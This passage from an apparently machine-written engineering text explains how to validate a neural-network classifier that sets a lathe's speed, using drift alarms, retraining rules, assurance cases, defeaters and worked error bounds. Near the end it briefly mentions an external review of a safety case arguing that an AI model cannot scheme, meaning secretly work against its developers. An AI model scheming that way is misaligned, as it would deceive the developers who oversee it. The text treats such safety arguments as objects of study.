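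The lathe's factory can audit accepted parts in the same way. Suppose someone checks a random 10% of all parts, or about six an hour, whatever their predicted class. If the classifier mislabels 0.20% of D parts as A, the audit will find one of these errors about every 1,670 hours. The load cell weighs every part and would normally detect the first such error within about 167 hours. The audit is more useful for problems that the load cell can't detect, such as B parts labeled as C, a new surface finish or a slow drift in the load cell. To detect that drift, the auditor needs a separate scale.

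### Alarms, records and stop criteria

A drift alarm compares recent production with what the classifier's developers expected. One simple measure is the number of D answers per shift. An eight-hour shift includes about 24 D parts, and the classifier should answer D about 25 times, including one or two mistakes. If the parts arrive in random order, the count will almost always be between 11 and 40, so the factory could set the alarm to sound when the count falls outside that range.

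If a coolant film made the classifier read half the D parts as A, the number of D answers would fall to about 13 per shift, which is abnormally low but not low enough to trigger the alarm. An alarm based on the total over two shifts would probably sound, but by then the classifier would have read 24 D parts as A. The load cell reading would contradict the classifier's answer on the first misread part. Counting these contradictions is therefore a much better alarm for the dangerous error, and the D count is a backup for changes that affect other types.

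Each alarm needs a response that the factory has chosen in advance, when nobody is under pressure to finish an order:

| Record | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A D part at A's full speed | One | Stop the lathe and reopen the validation |
| The classifier answers A and the load cell finds a D | Two in 1,000 hours | Capped speed until an engineer finds the cause |
| D answers in one shift | Fewer than 11 or more than 40 | Check the camera and a sample of parts |
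| Load cell unplugged or bypassed | Once | Capped speed until someone repairs and tests it |

The second limit follows from the safety calculation. With a load cell that misses one misread D in 1,000, the classifier may read one D in 3,000 as A, which means one disagreement every 1,000 hours on average. At exactly that rate, two or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of 1,000-hour periods, so some of these alarms will be false. This is acceptable because running at the capped speed reduces output by only 14%. Two disagreements in the same shift deserve special attention, since a frozen network repeats its mistakes whenever the same conditions return.

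To find the cause of an incident, the engineer needs the photograph, the four scores, the weight, the light reading, the commanded speed and the version of the classifier's weights. The lathe should keep the same data for parts it handled normally, because a photograph of a misread D is hard to interpret without others from the same shift.

### Retraining reopens the validation

When the records reveal an error, the developers will want to add the photograph to the training set and retrain the network. The factory can't treat the retrained network as a small update, because even networks trained on the same data can make different errors, as Doran's two training runs on handwritten digits showed. The two networks shared one false positive, an ambiguous digit that some people would label a four and others a nine, but their other errors differed.

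Doran argues that safety work needs qualified training software whose output is deterministic and traceable. Fixing the software's random choices would help an assessor reproduce the same weights. But the weights will change once the developers add photographs, and the effect of that change on D parts still needs a test.

It can be hard to confirm that retraining has improved a model. At CERN, Grönroos and colleagues retrained a network from new random weights, with 2.1 times as many abnormal patches, and compared both versions on images that neither had trained on. The original missed 7 of 136 abnormal images and the retrained version missed 5. They call the retrained model significantly better, but a difference of two images could easily be chance. The totals also don't show whether the new version misses any images that the old one caught. For the lathe, the developers should list every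 D part on which the old and new versions of the classifier disagree.

The factory also has to prevent accidental changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard requires checksums for safety settings. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does. The lathe can calculate one from the network's weights at every start and stay at the capped speed if it differs from the one in the validation record. A match shows that the weights are the ones the validator tested, but not that they are good.

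How much of the validation to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | Tests on D parts, joint test with the load cell, shadow trial |
| New lamp or lens | Tests on D parts in the new light, lens and camera tests |
| New computer | Late-answer, stale-image and restart tests, and a comparison of answers on stored photographs |
| New part type | Hazard analysis, then everything that follows from it |
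| New weight limits | Load-cell tests with the lightest and heaviest A and the lightest D |

Good records make this much faster. In a year of 4,000 hours, the lathe photographs about 12,000 D parts, and the load cell and production order confirm their type independently of the classifier. If the developers keep these photographs out of training, they can run a new version on all of them in about 20 minutes. If it misreads none, the upper bound on its error rate for D parts would be 0.025%, below the limit of one in 3,000 that applies when the load cell works as claimed. The first validation would have taken 3,000 hours to collect enough D parts to meet that limit.

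Like any test set, this archive becomes less reliable with repeated use, so the developers need to count the versions they try and set aside new photographs for the final test. The archive also covers only last year's conditions, so the factory should run the new version in shadow while the old one continues to work with the load cell, and switch over only after the validator approves the results.

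## Writing a claim that the evidence supports

By now the lathe's builder could have test results, weighings, fault tests and shadow-trial records. None of these shows by itself that the lathe is safe, so the builder also has to explain how together they support that claim. Engineers do this in an assurance case, a structured written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions.

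### The parts of an assurance case

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) quotes the international definition of an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the lathe never turns a D part at A's full speed". The evidence consists of records, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and an assumption is something the argument relies on without proving.

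Counter-evidence, which safety engineers call a defeater, is any reason to doubt one of these parts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a log entry of a D part being run at A's full speed. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason to believe the claim. For example, if the 1,000 test photographs of D parts turned out to show only 40 different parts, the lathe might still be safe, but the test would be much weaker evidence.

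Many engineers draw the assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the diagram divides a large claim into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it, and attaches the context and assumptions to the claims they affect. The argument holds only in that context, so moving the lathe to a darker factory can invalidate it even if nobody changes the lathe.

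### A person detector beside a robot arm

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS describe an industrial example in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. Three ceiling cameras watch the area around a robot arm, and a neural network looks for people so that the arm can stop before it hits anyone. Driverless transport vehicles use the same area, but the arm doesn't have to stop for them. The reasoning in the paper contains all five parts of an assurance case:

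| Part | Person detector |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network misses people rarely enough for performance level b, or less than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour |
| Evidence | In 2,520 test frames, it missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people |
| Argument | The system combines nine frames in a row, and $0.2518^9$ is less than $10^{-5}$ |
| Assumption | Misses in successive frames are independent |
| Counter-evidence | The network has trouble with people who bend down to tie a shoe or carry a large box |

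The 25% miss rate is high partly because the researchers put many difficult cases in the test set, such as people hidden behind objects. In theory, combining nine frames reduces it to about $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$. Kurzidem and colleagues write that this requires the frames to be statistically independent. Their own evidence suggests that the frames aren't independent, since someone tying a shoe stays bent over for several seconds.

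The calculation also compares a miss rate per person with a limit per hour. If three people an hour walked into the arm's reach, there would still be about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ misses an hour with nine independent frames, which is over the limit.

The researchers responded by using several camera angles and adding a conventional motion detector. The motion detector is a good choice because it doesn't need to recognise a human shape, though it could miss someone who crouches and keeps still. They present this work as one round of a repeated process and don't claim that the detector is ready for use.

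### Four kinds of evidence

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) traces how a failure develops, which can reveal such gaps. At the lathe, the developers might have trained the network without images of coolant. The network's weakness is then its reliance on the edge of D's flange. When a film of coolant hides that edge, the network misclassifies D as A. This error becomes a dangerous failure only if the load cell doesn't block A's full speed.

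Burton sorts the evidence into four categories, which apply to different points in this chain:

| Category | Evidence at the lathe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | D parts read as A in the test and shadow trial | Conditions that the sample missed |
| Weaknesses of the model | Coverage table, brightness tests, heatmaps | How often those conditions occur |
| Measures during operation | Load cell, lens check, speed cap | Causes that defeat several protections |
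| Measures during design | Choice of training images, limits on lighting | Whether the measures worked |

No category is normally enough by itself, so the argument has to combine them.

Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract:

$$\text{for every input } i:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G\bigl(i, M(i)\bigr)$$

Whenever an input $i$ meets the assumptions $A$, the system's output $M(i)$ must meet the guarantee $G$. For the lathe, $A$ is the operating domain and $G$ is that a D part never runs at the full speed for A parts. The builder can only infer from limited evidence that the guarantee holds. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. The model helps the builder see where the inference goes beyond the evidence, but it gives no formula for how far.

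### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Developers can build the assurance case while they build the classifier. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), describes a six-stage method for this. The stages produce 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which independently applied AMLAS to a car's emergency brake.

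For the lathe, the team would first write down the classifier's job, its surroundings and the hazard. It would then use the hazard to set a limit on D parts read as A, decide which images the datasets need, and log every version it trains and why it chose the one it did. People who didn't develop the model would verify it. Finally, the team would test the classifier on the lathe's computer and plan how to monitor it.

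Translating the safety requirement into a machine-learning measure is difficult. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They combine this requirement with two others, on false detections and position, into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Kurzidem and colleagues consider this score unsuitable for safety because it can hide dangerous errors. Their objection is sound, since two detectors could both score 0.90 and miss very different numbers of stop signs. Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to justify the threshold against the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise measures as an open question.

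ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to series-production road vehicles, so it doesn't cover the lathe. Kurzidem and colleagues nevertheless borrowed its development cycle for their robot cell.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains the specification's requirements. Developers verify the AI system against its own safety requirements, then validate it inside the complete vehicle. Every component test needs pass and fail criteria. If the AI meets its requirements for only some of its possible inputs, the developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. At the lathe, the classifier's developers would have to tell the machine's designer that they have only 25 photographs of D parts with one lamp out, so that the designer can make the lathe slow down when a lamp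 fails.

Hawkins's example also shows how a written data requirement exposes a mismatch. The car will drive in the UK, but its 52,000 images come from German roads. The developers check the images and remove those of signs that don't apply in the UK. The remaining images are relevant, but the set may still lack some British signs.

### When inputs fall outside the intended scope

A test bound applies only within the operating domain, so the argument must also account for inputs from outside it. Kläs and colleagues show how to do this for a classifier that detects stop signs on public roads in Germany. They require 0.9999 confidence that the probability of the classifier missing a sign without giving a warning is at most 0.002. If the car never leaves the operating domain, the classifier passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs.

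But the car might cross into France, or Germany might change the design of its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the classifier always fails there:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1-p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is the upper bound on the miss rate from the test, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that an input lies outside the scope. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.0005, the test has to show that

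$$p_{\text{test}} \le \frac{0.002-0.0005}{1-0.0005} \approx 0.0015$$

This allows about 105 misses instead of 148. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong label could hide a miss, the test limit falls further, to 0.0005, or about 25 misses.

Checks during operation can justify a higher test limit. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at the chosen confidence level. The limit then rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021, before any allowance for wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues also give credit for using GPS to detect that the car has left Germany, but none for general detectors of unfamiliar images, because nobody has a representative sample of such images to test them on.

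$p_{\text{out}}$ is the weakest number in the formula because it depends partly on expert judgement. For the lathe without a load cell, $p_{\text{out}}$ alone would have to be less than one in three million, and no expert could credibly promise that.

### Three claims about the lathe

A sales brochure might describe the classifier like this:

> Part classifier, validated at 99.7%.

This overstates the evidence, because the developers have only measured accuracy on a test set. The reader also can't tell which version they tested or under what lighting.

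A second version describes the test alone:

> Version 1 of the classifier gave 12 wrong answers on 4,000 test photographs. It classified none of the 1,000 type D parts as type A. If these parts are a random sample of the type D parts the lathe will receive, the rate of this error is below 0.30%, with 95% confidence.

This is true, but 0.30% is 9,000 times the limit for a classifier without an independent check. With only this evidence, the builder can still sell the lathe if the speed cap is permanently on.

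To allow A's full speed, the builder needs a claim about the whole machine. Suppose a later version of the classifier reads 16,000 different D parts without calling any of them A. Ten lathes with the same weights could collect these in about 530 hours each, running at the capped speed. Suppose also that the load cell weighs 3,700 D parts without a miss, and that the lathe passes every test in its validation plan. The builder could then write:

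> This claim covers the lathe with classifier version 2, its load cell and its speed cap, within operating domain 2 and with at most 3 type D parts an hour. With 95% confidence, misreading will cause the lathe to turn a type D part at the full speed for type A parts less than once in a million hours. We assume that at most one D part in 10,000 arrives outside the operating domain, and that the load cell is no more likely to miss a misread or out-of-domain D part than any other D part. The lathe did not command A's full speed in any of the eight situations in the validation plan, which include a forced wrong class and a failed camera. The claim ends if anyone changes the classifier's weights, the lamp, the lens, the computer, the part types or the weight limits, or if a D part runs at A's full speed. It does not apply while the load cell is out of use.

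Each clause has a purpose:

| Clause | Why the builder includes it |
|---|---|
| Classifier version, load cell and speed cap | Retraining can change the classifier's errors and the share of them that the load cell catches |
| Operating domain 2 | The factory can compare its lighting, lens and suppliers with the written limits |
| At most 3 D parts an hour | Ten times as many D parts would mean ten times as many dangerous events |
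| Misreading, less than once in a million hours | This limits the dangerous error and leaves hardware failures to a separate assessment |
| 95% confidence | A worse classifier or load cell could have passed its test by luck |
| The two assumptions | The bound fails if either is wrong, so a reviewer needs to see them |
| Tested responses | They show what the lathe does after errors that the classifier hasn't yet made |
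| Events that end the claim | Evidence about the old lathe may not apply to the changed one |

To get the bound, the builder divides the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally between the classifier test and the load-cell test. The 16,000 clean D parts then give an error bound of 0.00023, and the 3,700 weighings give a miss bound of 0.0010. With the stop-sign formula, the number of dangerous events an hour is at most

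$$3 \times \bigl(0.00023 \times 0.9999 + 0.0001\bigr) \times 0.0010 \approx 9.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

This uses almost the whole target of $10^{-6}$. A real builder would need a lower figure to leave room for hardware failures, and would still have to meet the other requirements for a performance level.

The second assumption is the easiest to challenge. A leaning D part is outside the operating domain and also makes the load cell read too low. If both the classifier and the load cell misread every out-of-domain part, there would be 0.0003 dangerous events an hour, 300 times the target. The builder could connect the position gauge in the loading station to the circuit that blocks A's speed, then test it with leaning parts. Without a fix like this, the builder should withdraw the claim and keep the speed cap on.

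### Questions for a reviewer

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outsiders examined an argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. They found that the top claim was incomplete, the definitions were inadequate, and some defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) were unresolved. Two reviewers each checked every step in one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work.

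A reviewer of the lathe can look for the same faults by asking:

- Which injury does the claim concern, and how did you derive the limit? "We aimed for 99.5% accuracy" is not an answer.
- Is the version you tested the one in the machine?
- How many different D parts did you test, and how many versions of the classifier did you try on them?
- Which conditions are outside the operating domain, and what does the lathe do when they occur?
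- What could make the classifier and the load cell fail on the same part?
- What happened when you forced the wrong class with a D part in the station?
- Which objections have you not resolved, and what would make you withdraw the claim?

The builder should be able to answer each question by pointing to a record. If the builder can cite only the test accuracy, the claim is unsupported.

### When the decision comes first

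A sceptic may object that an assurance case is just paperwork. A builder who has already promised the lathe to a customer has an incentive to collect favourable evidence, and a long document can make a weak argument look thorough.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with the most advanced AI models, largely accepts this criticism. It calls constructing a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning" and expects confirmation bias, overconfidence and groupthink to affect the result. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that unstated assumptions can lead to false confidence and that some organisations search for objections only once. Research on bias explains why an assurance case might lead people to put an unsafe machine into use, but it doesn't show how often this has happened. The review of DeepMind's case is more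 direct evidence that a team can leave serious gaps in its own argument.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes documenting the search for defeaters (objections to the argument) in the assurance case, just as safety engineers document hazards. It also proposes a countercase, which is a full argument that the top-level claim is false. Outside reviewers help counter bias, but they usually arrive late, when changing the design is expensive. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Defeater Cards* that engineers document each objection in a standard format, which would make objections easier to review and less likely to be lost.

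Some engineers also count how many objections they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means nine out of ten are resolved. The builder can easily inflate this count by adding trivial objections and resolving them. At the lathe, the unresolved objection could be the one about the leaning part, which would matter more than the other nine together.

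These remedies work best if the builder adopts them before the results are in. The builder can set the pass limits before testing and ask someone with no stake in the sale to write a countercase, which would try to show how the lathe could still throw a D part, probably starting with one that leans. If the builder couldn't answer it, the lathe would have to stay at the capped speed, even if the customer had ordered a faster one.
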